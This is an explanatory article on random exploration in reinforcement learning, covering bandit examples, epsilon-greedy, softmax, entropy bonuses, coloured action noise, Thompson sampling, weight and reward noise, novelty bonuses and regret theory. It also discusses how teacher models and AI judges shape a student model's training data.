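# Random exploration in learning agents, and the risks when AI models train each other

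## Why does a learning agent need to explore, and how can one model train another?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers in future. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play games, control robots and, more recently, answer questions in ordinary language. Because the training data come from the program's own actions, developers often build some chance into its behaviour, so that it occasionally does something other than what currently looks best. This is called random exploration. Many language models now also learn partly from other models, which write their training examples or grade their answers. Both kinds of training depend heavily on how much the training data vary and who controls that variation.

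### Agents, policies and rewards

The program that learns is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent observes the current situation, or state, and takes an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The agent starts with no information about what the heater does, so at first it switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature. It learns only after many attempts to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

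That rule is the agent's policy. A policy can be deterministic, always giving the same action in the same state, or it can assign a probability to each action and pick one at random according to those probabilities. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many numerical settings that training adjusts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game of chess or a robot's walk across a room until it arrives or falls over.

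The agent's goal is a high return, meaning the total reward over a rollout, and this can conflict with a high reward at the next step. Many tasks weight later rewards less than earlier ones by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.5, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the conflict between immediate reward and return with a drone that relays wireless signals. If the drone stays above a dense crowd of users, it earns a high reward now, but its battery is low and the mission may soon fail. Flying off to recharge lowers the immediate reward but may well raise the return.

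A language model fits the same scheme with a few changes. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. Lambert counts one prompt plus one finished answer as a complete rollout, with a single reward for the whole answer and normally no discounting. The reward may come from a mechanical check, such as whether a final answer is correct or a piece of software passes its tests, and is then called a verifiable reward. It may also come from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Unlike the thermostat, which starts from nothing, a language model has already learned from a large body of text before reinforcement learning begins. Its early attempts are therefore far from random, and the range of things it tries at first comes from that earlier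 training.

### Data that depend on the learner

In supervised learning, a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A classifier might learn to recognise animals from 100,000 captioned photographs. If it mistakes a fox for a dog, the caption still gives the right answer, and the mistake doesn't change which photograph it sees next.

Reinforcement learning has neither of these advantages. The reward gives information only about the action the agent took. Each action also affects the agent's future states and the data it collects from them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that this breaks an assumption made in much of learning theory, that data points are independent draws from one unchanging source.

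Suppose a robot must find its charging station in a building. If it never opens the door to the room with the charger, it collects no data about that room, and more training on its existing data will not reveal where the charger is. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) regard this reliance on self-gathered data as what sets reinforcement learning apart from other kinds of machine learning, and often as the limit on how well an agent performs. An agent that visits only a small part of its environment has little to base its decisions on, but it gives up reward it could have collected when it spends time in unfamiliar parts.

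This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent exploits when it takes the action that currently looks best, and explores when it takes a different action to learn what it leads to. The choice matters more in tasks with many steps, because it affects both what the agent learns immediately and what it can learn later.

An agent can explore at random, or it can use directed exploration, which seeks out what is new or uncertain. A robot exploring at random might toss a coin at every junction, while a directed one might count its visits and head for the room it has seen least. Much of the appeal of tossing a coin is that it needs no record-keeping, but it ignores whether the robot has already been down a corridor twenty times or whether a staircase lies ahead.

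### A greedy learner with two arms

Even the simplest problem in the field, the multi-armed bandit, shows how an agent that never explores can do badly. The problem (named after an old term for slot machines) has only one state, and the agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms to pull. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and both otherwise give nothing. The agent does not know these probabilities, so it tracks each arm's average reward so far. It is purely greedy: it pulls each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the higher average, tossing a coin when the averages are equal.

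The first two pulls can turn out in four ways.

| First pull of A | First pull of B | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays 1 | pays 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | The learner pulls A for ever |
| pays 0 | pays 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | The learner pulls B for ever |
| pays 1 | pays 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | The averages tie at 1, and the learner may settle on either arm |
| pays 0 | pays 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | The averages tie at 0 until one arm pays, and the learner then keeps that arm |

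If A pays on its first pull and B does not, B's average is 0 and A's is 1. A's average will fall towards 0.5 with more pulls, but it can never reach 0, because the first payout keeps it at 1/n or higher after n pulls. A therefore always looks better, so the policy never pulls B again and cannot correct its estimate of B. With probability 0.2, the learner permanently abandons the better arm after trying it once.

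The true probability of ending up on the wrong arm is higher still. If neither arm pays at first, the learner chooses by coin toss until one does, and A pays first with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.3), or about 0.45. This adds roughly 0.09. Even when both arms pay on the first pull, a run of bad luck can leave B with a low average that A's average never falls below. A learner that settles on B after the opposite start has no better evidence, since it has pulled A only once, and it is right by luck.

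Each pull of A earns 0.1 less on average than a pull of B, so a learner stuck on A is behind by about 100 after 1,000 pulls and about 1,000 after 10,000. This shortfall against the best arm is called regret. Averaged over all learners, the 0.2 chance of getting stuck on A alone adds 0.02 to regret per pull, and that amount never shrinks. Researchers in this field treat regret that keeps growing in proportion to the number of pulls as failure, because a learner that eventually identified B would have less and less regret per pull.

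Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, present a two-armed case of this kind as the classic example behind the belief that greedy learners do poorly. They also point out that a crowd can act as a greedy learner. If every customer of an online shop reads the earlier reviews and picks whatever looks best, nobody has a reason to try a product for the benefit of later customers, and a good product whose first buyer was unlucky may never get a second buyer.

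*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces the greedy learner's failure to partial feedback, meaning that the learner sees only the outcome of its own choice, and not to the fact that the data come in sequence. If the learner could see after every round what both arms would have paid, the two averages would settle near 0.5 and 0.6, and the greedy choice would end up being B even though the data still arrived one round at a time. Chance in the payouts matters too. If each arm always paid its own fixed amount, one pull of each would show which was better, and there would be nothing left to explore.

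A little randomness is enough to keep the learner from getting stuck on A. If it picks an arm by coin toss on one pull in ten, it pulls B about 50 times in 1,000 rounds, which is plenty to show that B's average is well above 0. Once B is the favourite, about 50 random pulls in every 1,000 still land on A, which reduces the total reward by about 5. A learner that chose at random on every pull would earn 0.55 per pull, more than one stuck on A but less than one that had found B and stayed there. How much randomness to add, and when to remove it, is therefore a practical decision, and there are several formulas for making it.

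### Learning from another model

An agent can also learn from training data or feedback that another model produces. The model that produces it is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Distillation is training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists several reasons for doing this: to move a large model's abilities into a smaller, cheaper one, to combine several specialists in a single model, or to teach behaviour that at first needs extra information in the prompt. The teacher can also be the student itself, shown the solution, rather than a stronger model.

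In the simplest arrangement, the teacher writes answers to many prompts and the student learns to predict those answers token by token, much as the classifier learned from its captions. Text that a model writes for this purpose is called generated data or synthetic data. Models can also write the prompts and filter out poor prompts and answers.

In AI feedback, by contrast, the student writes the answers, the teacher grades them or picks the better of two, and these judgments become the training signal. In self-play, an agent trains against or alongside copies or earlier versions of itself, so each copy is part of the other's environment.

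A student that learns from generated answers is much like the greedy learner, since it can learn only from what the teacher's behaviour happens to contain. Suppose a teacher can solve a type of mathematical problem by two methods and uses the less common one in 2% of its answers. If a developer collects 20 answers, the probability that none of them contains the rarer method is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. All 20 answers may be correct, so the developer may not notice that the student has no example of a method that might be the only one that works on harder problems. With 100 answers, the probability of missing it falls to about 0.13. Unlike the bandit learner, a student usually brings knowledge from earlier training, and it may have met the rarer method there. But a student that trains on a fixed file of answers cannot request more, whereas the bandit learner could pull B at any time if its policy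 allowed it.

Another gap appears after training, when the student has to write by itself. Song and Zheng describe a student that takes a wrong step halfway through a mathematical solution. The teacher's solution did not contain that mistake, so it does not show how to continue from it. The student is now in a state that its training data did not cover, as the robot would be on the far side of the unopened door.

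Small errors can add up badly in this way. If a student goes wrong with probability ε = 0.001 at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first mistake, the expected number of bad steps in a task of T steps is roughly εT²/2. For T = 100 that is about 5, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step, and doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number. Lambert cautions that for language models this argument is an analogy, not a guarantee, because it treats each action as simply right or wrong, while distillation usually compares whole sets of probabilities over possible next tokens. Still, it explains why developers may prefer to have the teacher correct the student's own attempts. The corrections then cover only the situations the student reaches, so the student, too, has to explore.

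With AI feedback, too, the student generates its own attempts, so their variation depends on its policy. The teacher controls the reward. If a judge's score replaces the payout in the two-armed example, and the judge consistently overrates A by 0.2, A's average score settles near 0.7 and B's near 0.6. More exploration won't help this learner because the error is in the scores. The more carefully it samples both arms, the more certain it becomes that A is better.

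A developer who trains a single agent therefore has to ask when the benefits of added randomness outweigh its drawbacks, when the agent's ordinary behaviour already varies enough, and when the extra randomness does harm. If the data or the grades come from another model, the developer also has to ask what can go wrong with that teacher. Its answers may leave out things the student needed, or its grades may reward the wrong answers. It may also pass on traits of its own that nobody meant to put in the data and that a reader of the data would not notice.

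## How is randomness put into an agent's behaviour?

The greedy learner choosing between two arms stopped getting stuck once it picked an arm by coin toss on one pull in ten. Developers can add randomness in several other ways. The random draw may change a single action, the agent's course for a whole rollout, the weights of its neural network or the reward it learns from. The methods also differ in how long the agent acts on one draw before making the next.

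### One draw for each action

Many of these methods start from an action value, written Q(s, a), which is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In a bandit, it is the average payout of an arm. The agent does not know the true values, so it estimates them from its data. Modern systems do this with a neural network.

Epsilon-greedy exploration takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it picks one of the K available actions at random, all equally likely. The random pick can also land on the favourite, so the probabilities are:

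P(favourite) = 1 − ε + ε/K

P(any other action) = ε/K

With ε = 0.1 and five actions, the favourite has probability 0.92 and each of the others 0.02. The agent makes a fresh draw at every step, so the chance of one particular sequence of ten non-favourite actions is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷. Developers often start with a high ε and lower it as the estimates improve. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Atari video games for 200 million frames and lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over one million of them.

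Epsilon-greedy gives the second-best action and the worst one the same probability. Softmax sampling, or Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability depend on the estimate:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all available actions b, and τ is the temperature. Take three actions with estimated values of 2, 1 and 0.

| Estimated value | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.5 |
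|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

As the temperature τ approaches zero, the policy becomes greedy, and as τ grows, the three probabilities approach one third each. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the estimates relative to τ. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves τ at 1, the policy becomes almost greedy.

Language models choose their tokens with the same formula. The network gives each possible next token a score, which takes the place of Q, and the model draws one token from the resulting probabilities. Dividing the scores by the temperature τ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/τ. The teacher described earlier uses the rarer of two mathematical methods in 2% of its answers. If a single token decides between the methods, the odds against the rarer one are 49 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At a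 temperature of 2 they are 7 to 1, so the rarer method appears in 12.5% of answers, and the probability that none of 20 answers uses it drops from 0.67 to 0.07. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds are 2,401 to 1. A higher temperature also makes other unlikely tokens more common, including wrong ones.

### A reward for staying random

Some agents learn the probabilities of their actions directly instead of computing them from value estimates. When an action pays off, training makes it more probable, and the agent then tries the alternatives less often. Unchecked, this can leave a policy that does the same thing every time. Developers measure how spread out the choices still are by the policy entropy:

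H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

With natural logarithms, the policy in the table has an entropy of 0.83 at τ = 1 and 0.44 at τ = 0.5. Three equally likely actions give log 3, about 1.10, and a policy that always takes the same action gives 0. An entropy bonus adds this number to what the agent tries to maximise:

J(π) = E[Σ_t (r_t + α H(π(·|s_t)))]

Here E stands for the average over rollouts, and α sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth. With α = 1 and the three values above, the greedy policy scores 2 + 0 = 2, and equal probabilities score 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. The softmax policy at temperature 1 scores 1.58 + 0.83 = 2.41, which is the highest possible score. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the score, so Q(a) − α log π(a) must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives the softmax formula with α in place of τ, so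 the bonus weight acts as a temperature in a one-step problem.

The entropy bonus affects randomness only by shaping the policy from which the agent samples its actions. In the A3C algorithm, the agent always samples from its current policy and has no separate exploration rule. Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017) explain in *Noisy Networks for Exploration* that developers often add an entropy term to A3C to discourage updates that would make the policy deterministic. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm for robot control, counts entropy as part of the return, so the agent also favours states in which it can stay random later.

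SAC can adjust α automatically to keep the entropy near a target. In *Fade to... Red?* (2026), López and Cruz set that target to minus the number of action dimensions, so −4 for a robot arm with four controls. The entropy of continuous actions can be negative because it is calculated from a probability density. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues point out in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the target usually stays constant throughout training. The agent must therefore remain about equally random on average, even after it has found the best policy.

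### Noise that carries over between steps

A robot's action is usually a set of numbers, such as the force at each joint, and the agent can vary it by adding noise:

a_t = μ(s_t) + σz_t

At each step t, the agent adds noise σz_t to the mean action μ(s_t) computed by the policy network, where z_t is a random number and σ sets the size of the noise. TD3, which has a deterministic policy, uses a fixed σ. In SAC, the network also computes σ for each state, and a squashing function keeps the final action within the motor's limits. By default, both algorithms use white noise, meaning that they draw each z_t independently, in this case from a normal distribution.

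Independent draws tend to cancel. Suppose each action shifts a robot's gripper a little, so that its position is the sum of its past actions. After n independent shifts of typical size 1, the gripper is typically about √n from where it started, or 10 after 100 steps. If the correlation between one draw and the next is ρ, and between draws k steps apart ρᵏ, the variance of the position is:

n + 2 Σ_k (n − k)ρᵏ, summed over k from 1 to n − 1

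For n = 100 and ρ = 0.9 this comes to about 1,720, and the square root gives a typical distance of 41. The individual shifts are no larger than before, but a push to the left tends to be followed by several more. In Mountain-Car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to climb the slope directly, so it must rock back and forth to gather speed. It needs pushes that keep the same direction for the length of a swing, which independent noise seldom produces.

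Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, named after two physicists who described the process in 1930, produces this kind of persistence:

z_t = z_{t−1} + θ(m − z_{t−1})dt + σ√dt · ξ_t

Each new value is the old value, pulled slightly towards a mean m, plus a small new random draw ξ_t. Hollenstein and colleagues took θ = 0.15, dt = 0.01 and m = 0 from a widely used software package. With these settings, the noise keeps 99.85% of its previous value at each step, and a deviation takes about 460 steps to halve.

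Coloured noise makes the degree of persistence adjustable. Any signal can be broken down into slow and fast oscillations, and its power spectrum S(f) gives the strength of the oscillations at each frequency f. In coloured noise,

S(f) ∝ 1/f^β

and the exponent β is the noise colour. White noise has β = 0 and is equally strong at all frequencies. In pink noise (β = 1) an oscillation that is ten times slower has ten times the power, and in red noise (β = 2) it has a hundred times the power. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise is closely related to red noise, according to *Pink Noise Is All You Need*.

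To generate a coloured sequence, López and Cruz draw random coefficients for all frequencies, multiply each by f^(−β/2), convert them into a sequence over time and rescale it to a variance of 1. Each value has the same normal distribution as in white noise, and only the relation between successive values differs. In *Colored Noise in PPO*, Hollenstein, Martius and Piater (2023) rely on this property to use coloured noise in an algorithm that has to learn from its own policy's actions, since each action, taken by itself, still follows the policy's distribution.

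López and Cruz also moved a simulated robot arm using only noise, in 100 rollouts of 50 steps for each colour of noise. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. A measure of how abruptly the commands changed fell from 2.35 with white noise to 0.12 with red.

Noise that carries an agent far may still cover a space poorly. In *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, López, Ernst and colleagues (2026) simulated random paths inside a square. The white-noise paths stayed near the centre, and the red-noise paths tended to get stuck at the edges. The noise's colour, set by β, can also change during training. The researchers raised β from 0.7 to 0.9, following a schedule they derived from videos of four infants. The infants' arm and leg movements became more persistent between the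 ages of 8 and 30 weeks.

Independent noise also cancels between actuators at a single moment. *DEP-RL* (Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues, 2022) considers a joint driven by n actuators, each supplying at most 1/n of the total force. If each actuator receives independent noise of variance σ², the variance of the total force is only σ²/n. With 50 actuators, the typical force is about a seventh of what one actuator supplying all the force would produce. Making the noise persist over time does not solve this, because the actuators must also pull together. For simulated limbs with many muscles, *DEP-RL* uses a controller that strengthens the links between sensors and muscles whose movements go together, and that takes over from the policy for short stretches within a rollout.

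### One draw for a whole rollout

An agent can also draw its randomness once, at the start of each rollout, and keep it until the rollout ends. In state-dependent noise, it draws a random function, such as a matrix that multiplies the state, and uses it to compute how to deviate from the policy's action in each state. If the agent returns to the same state within a rollout, it deviates in the same way again.

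Thompson sampling randomly draws a belief about the task, rather than a deviation from the agent's usual behaviour. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with three arms. The first has paid out 600 times in 1,000 pulls, the second 400 times in 1,000 and the third twice in five. The second and third both average 0.4, but the second is almost certainly worse than the first, while five pulls are too few to tell much about the third.

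The agent represents what it has learned about each arm as a beta distribution, a curve over payout probabilities between 0 and 1. The curve's two parameters both start at 1, which makes all payout probabilities equally plausible. Each payout adds 1 to the first parameter and each failure adds 1 to the second, so the third arm, with two payouts and three failures, has the curve Beta(3, 4). On every turn the agent draws a payout probability at random from each arm's curve, pulls the arm with the highest draw and updates that arm's curve. The agent's probability of pulling an arm therefore equals the probability that the arm is the best one, given the data so far.

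| | Arm 1 (600 of 1,000) | Arm 2 (400 of 1,000) | Arm 3 (2 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.82 | about 0 | 0.18 |

Epsilon-greedy and softmax use only the averages, so they treat the second and third arms alike. Thompson sampling uses almost all its experiments on the third. It chooses at random, but the probabilities depend on what is still unknown, so Amin and colleagues class it as directed exploration and the other two as undirected.

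In a task with many steps, the agent's belief covers the values of all actions in all states, and it matters how long the agent keeps each draw from that belief. Suppose a reward lies ten steps to the right of the start, and the agent has no evidence yet for going left or right. If it makes a new draw at every step, it goes left about as often as right, and it reaches the reward within ten steps with probability 1/1,024. If it keeps one draw for the whole rollout, and that draw happens to favour "right" everywhere, it goes straight to the reward.

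Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) built such an agent in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*. Its network has a shared body and ten separate output sections, or heads, each of which estimates all the action values. At the start of a rollout the agent picks one head at random and acts greedily on that head's estimates until the end. The heads begin with different random weights and can also train on different random subsets of the data. A head can come to favour a whole path by overrating one untried action, because value learning passes that estimate back to the states that lead there.

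Another way to make the estimates differ is to add noise to the data they are fitted to. Russo and colleagues describe a set of models, each fitted to the observed outcomes plus its own random errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, they shift an average over 1,000 observations by about 0.016 and an average over five by about 0.22. The models' estimates are therefore close for well-tried actions and further apart for rarely tried ones. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) extends this idea to value estimates in many-step tasks. Drawing one agent per rollout is still in use. A comparison method in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) trains several independent SAC agents and picks one at random to collect the data each time.

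### Noise in the network's weights

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a table of weights w and adds a set of constants b, so y = wx + b. Fortunato and colleagues replaced this in their NoisyNet agents with a noisy version:

y = (μʷ + σʷ ⊙ zʷ)x + μᵇ + σᵇ ⊙ zᵇ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and zʷ and zᵇ are random numbers. Each weight has a mean μ and its own noise size σ, and training adjusts both. If noise in a weight lowers the agent's performance, training can shrink that noise. The developer picks only the starting noise level, whereas epsilon-greedy also requires planning how ε will fall.

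A change in the weights affects the agent's choices in every state, and the effect stays consistent until the agent draws new noise. The agent does this after each training update, so how long the noise lasts depends on the algorithm. DQN, an algorithm that learns action values, makes one update per action in this design, so it gets new noise before every action. The A3C version keeps the same noise for several steps. Fortunato and colleagues note that NoisyNet is not a form of Thompson sampling, since the learned noise does not necessarily settle at a level that reflects what the agent still has to learn.

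Evolution strategies use weight noise both to explore and to learn. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, make n noisy copies of the network's parameters θ, run a complete rollout with each copy and record its return F_i. Then they move the parameters towards the noise that did well:

θ ← θ + η · (1/(nσ)) Σ_i F_i z_i

Here z_i is the noise in copy i, σ is the size of the noise and η is the size of the update. Suppose there is a single parameter, σ = 0.1, and two copies have opposite noise, z = +1 and z = −1. If their returns are 12 and 8, the estimate is (12 − 8)/(2 × 0.1) = 20, so the return seems to rise by 20 for each unit added to the parameter. The calculation uses only the return of each rollout and requires no record of which action produced which reward.

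Weight noise is drawn once per rollout, so the learning signal does not get noisier with every extra step, as it does when noise is drawn separately for each action. But weight noise does not guarantee varied behaviour. Salimans and colleagues found that in some Atari games the altered networks tended to always choose the same action, whatever was on the screen. They had to change how the network normalises its inputs to make it more sensitive to small differences in the image.

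### Noise in the reward

All the methods so far leave the environment's own rewards as they are, although the entropy bonus adds a term to them. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, add chance to the reward itself:

r′ = r + z, with z drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The value of σ decreases linearly during training, from a maximum to a minimum that can be zero. The PPO agent uses the noisy reward in its next policy update. The SAC agent stores the noise with the experience and scales the noise down when it later trains on that experience.

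Noise of this kind matters most when rewards are rare. In a maze where only the exit gives a reward, the agent may settle into repeating the same few moves. Random rewards push its value estimates up in some places and down in others, so the action it prefers keeps changing. Ma and colleagues prove that one training step on noisy targets leaves the network's average output the same in expectation but makes its outputs vary more across inputs. Under a softmax, wider gaps between action values lower the policy entropy, so the agent doesn't act more randomly at any one moment. The extra variety has to come from preferences that differ between states and shift during training. The agent also doesn't draw more noise where it has less experience, so the method is still random exploration.

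### Paying for novelty

Directed exploration can also change the reward, with a term that depends on what the agent has already seen. Ali Taïga and colleagues write the general form as:

r = e + βi

Here e is the reward from the environment, i is a bonus that the agent computes for itself and β is the weight of the bonus (not the noise colour). The simplest bonus comes from visit counts, for example i = 1/√N for a state the agent has visited N times. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

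In a video game the exact same screen may never appear twice, so plain counts are of little use. Pseudo-counts instead use a model that estimates how probable each screen is. If the model gives a screen probability ρ before training on it and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is N = 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1). When training raises the probability by 25%, the pseudo-count is 4 and the bonus is 0.5. When training raises it by only 1%, the pseudo-count is 100 and the screen is treated as familiar.

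Another bonus is the size of a prediction error. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the agent predicts a summary of the next state, and its bonus is the squared difference between the prediction and what happened:

i = ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

The network that produces the summary φ learns by working out which action led from one state to the next, so it has reason to keep the parts of a scene that the agent's actions affect. Random network distillation uses a simpler prediction task. A network f with random weights that never change turns each state into some numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce them:

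i = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The error is small for states similar to those the agent has already visited and large for unfamiliar ones.

Bonuses like these usually add to random exploration rather than replace it. Ali Taïga and colleagues kept epsilon-greedy in all their bonus-driven agents. A random action sets an agent back by little more than one step, but a bonus changes what the agent tries to achieve and may reward the wrong thing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a bonus equal to how surprising an observation is. On average, that bonus equals the entropy of the agent's own forecast. A display that shows a fair coin toss at every step would give a bonus of log 2 each time, forever, even after the agent had learned that the coin was fair, so the agent could do best by watching the display. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*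 (2025) traces the problem to bonuses that mix two kinds of uncertainty, the agent's lack of knowledge and the randomness in the environment. More data reduce only the lack of knowledge, so a bonus based on that alone fades as the agent learns. A bonus that also rewards randomness can leave the final policy worse at the original task.

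## When is random exploration enough in theory?

Random exploration keeps an agent from getting stuck but costs it some reward. Theorists weigh the two effects by measuring regret, the shortfall against always taking the best action. In a bandit with several arms, the expected regret after T pulls is:

R(T) = Σ_a Δ_a · E[N_a(T)]

Here Δ_a is the best arm's average payout minus arm a's, and E[N_a(T)] is the expected number of times the agent pulls arm a. In the earlier example, arm A pays 0.5 on average and arm B pays 0.6, so the regret is 0.1 times the expected number of pulls of A.

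### How fast regret grows

Even after an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has learned that B is better, it keeps picking A at random, which adds 0.005 per pull to its regret on average. That adds up to 50 after 10,000 pulls and 5,000 after a million. Its regret grows linearly, as the greedy learner's does, but because it keeps exploring when it no longer needs to, rather than because it gets stuck in some runs.

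Lowering ε over time avoids most of the waste. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a schedule for K arms, ε_t = K/(d²t), where d must be smaller than the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. Under this schedule, regret after T pulls grows only like K log T/d². For our two arms, a d just under 0.1 gives ε_t of about 200/t. The agent picks at random for the first 200 pulls, then on about one pull in 50 around the 10,000th and one in 5,000 around the millionth. Over a million pulls, it makes about 1,900 random picks and loses about 95 in reward to them, instead of 5,000.

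The schedule depends heavily on a good guess at the gap. With d = 0.01, the agent would choose at random for its first 20,000 pulls, adding 1,000 to its regret. With d = 0.5, it would pull each arm at random only about 50 times in a million pulls, too few to tell 0.5 from 0.6 reliably. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a schedule that does not require the gap, ε_t = (K log t/t)^(1/3), but its guarantee is weaker because regret may grow roughly like t^(2/3). At that rate, halving the average loss per pull takes about eight times as many pulls.

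Thompson sampling doesn't need a schedule or knowledge of the gap, because the agent's random draws vary less as its beliefs become more certain. Thompson proposed the method in 1933, and Agrawal and Goyal proved in 2012 that its regret is also logarithmic.

No strategy that works well on every problem can do better than logarithmic regret. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved this in 1985, and *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) restates their result. Such a strategy must pull each inferior arm at least in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of pulls, and more often the harder that arm is to tell from the best one.

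The two-armed example shows why. Suppose A instead paid slightly more than 0.6, making it the better arm. After n pulls, bad luck could still make A look like an arm that pays 0.5, with a probability of roughly e^(−0.0204n). (The number 0.0204 measures how different payout rates of 0.5 and 0.6 are.) A learner that gave up on A would then lose reward on all its remaining pulls, so it has to reduce this probability to about 1/T. That takes about log T/0.0204, or 49 log T, pulls of A. With a million pulls in total, this means about 680 pulls of A and a regret of about 68.

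Lai and Robbins also introduced the upper confidence bound, according to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024). An agent that uses it adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's estimated reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. This is directed exploration, and it can reach the Lai-Robbins limit without any randomness.

### When a greedy learner does well

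The greedy learner got stuck on A because A's payouts carry no information about B. Now suppose the learner knows from the start that the two average payouts add up to 1.1. After pulling A many times, it learns that A pays 0.5 on average, so B must pay 0.6, and it switches to B without exploring on purpose.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) turn this into a general test in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. They look for a decoy, an alternative set of payouts that the learner cannot rule out in advance. In a decoy, an inferior arm pays what it really pays, but it is the best arm. For example, if A really pays 0.5 and B really pays 0.6, and the learner does not know their sum, then "A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.4" is a decoy. A learner that pulls only A sees the same data whether B pays 0.4 or 0.6.

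For problems with finitely many possible sets of payouts, Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy learner has logarithmic regret if there is no decoy. If there is a decoy, a greedy learner that starts by pulling each arm once has linear regret. Any sensible algorithm does well on problems without decoys, so the greedy learner's success on them is weak evidence in its favor. The linear regret can also be very small in practice, since the proof guarantees only some positive probability of getting stuck. They also found decoys in almost all instances of several standard families of bandits, including those where an arm's payout is a weighted sum of its features.

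A greedy agent may not need random exploration when the cases it faces vary. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and the best arm can differ from patient to patient. A greedy agent then tries different arms because different patients come in. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that a greedy policy is asymptotically optimal with two arms if payouts depend linearly on the information and the patients are diverse enough. With more arms, the proof guarantees success only with some probability. The paper therefore proposes a policy that starts greedy, tests whether its data vary enough, and switches to a standard exploration method if they don't. Under similar diversity conditions, *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that the greedy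 learner's regret, averaged over the problems it might face, grows almost as slowly as the best algorithm's.

Diversity has to cover every feature that affects the payout. Slivkins and colleagues construct an example in which one arm has a feature that no other arm shares. If the agent wrongly believes this feature lowers the payout, it avoids the arm, and varied cases on the other arms never correct the mistake.

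A greedy learner can also do well when many arms are nearly as good as the best. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) examines this case. Bad luck may make the learner stop choosing the best arm, but another good one is usually available. One sufficient condition is having many more than √T arms, where T is the number of pulls, with average payouts spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 10,000 pulls, that means well over 100 arms. In *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jedor and Louëdec (2021) get near-optimal worst-case guarantees for very large or infinite sets of arms by running the greedy rule on a sample of them.

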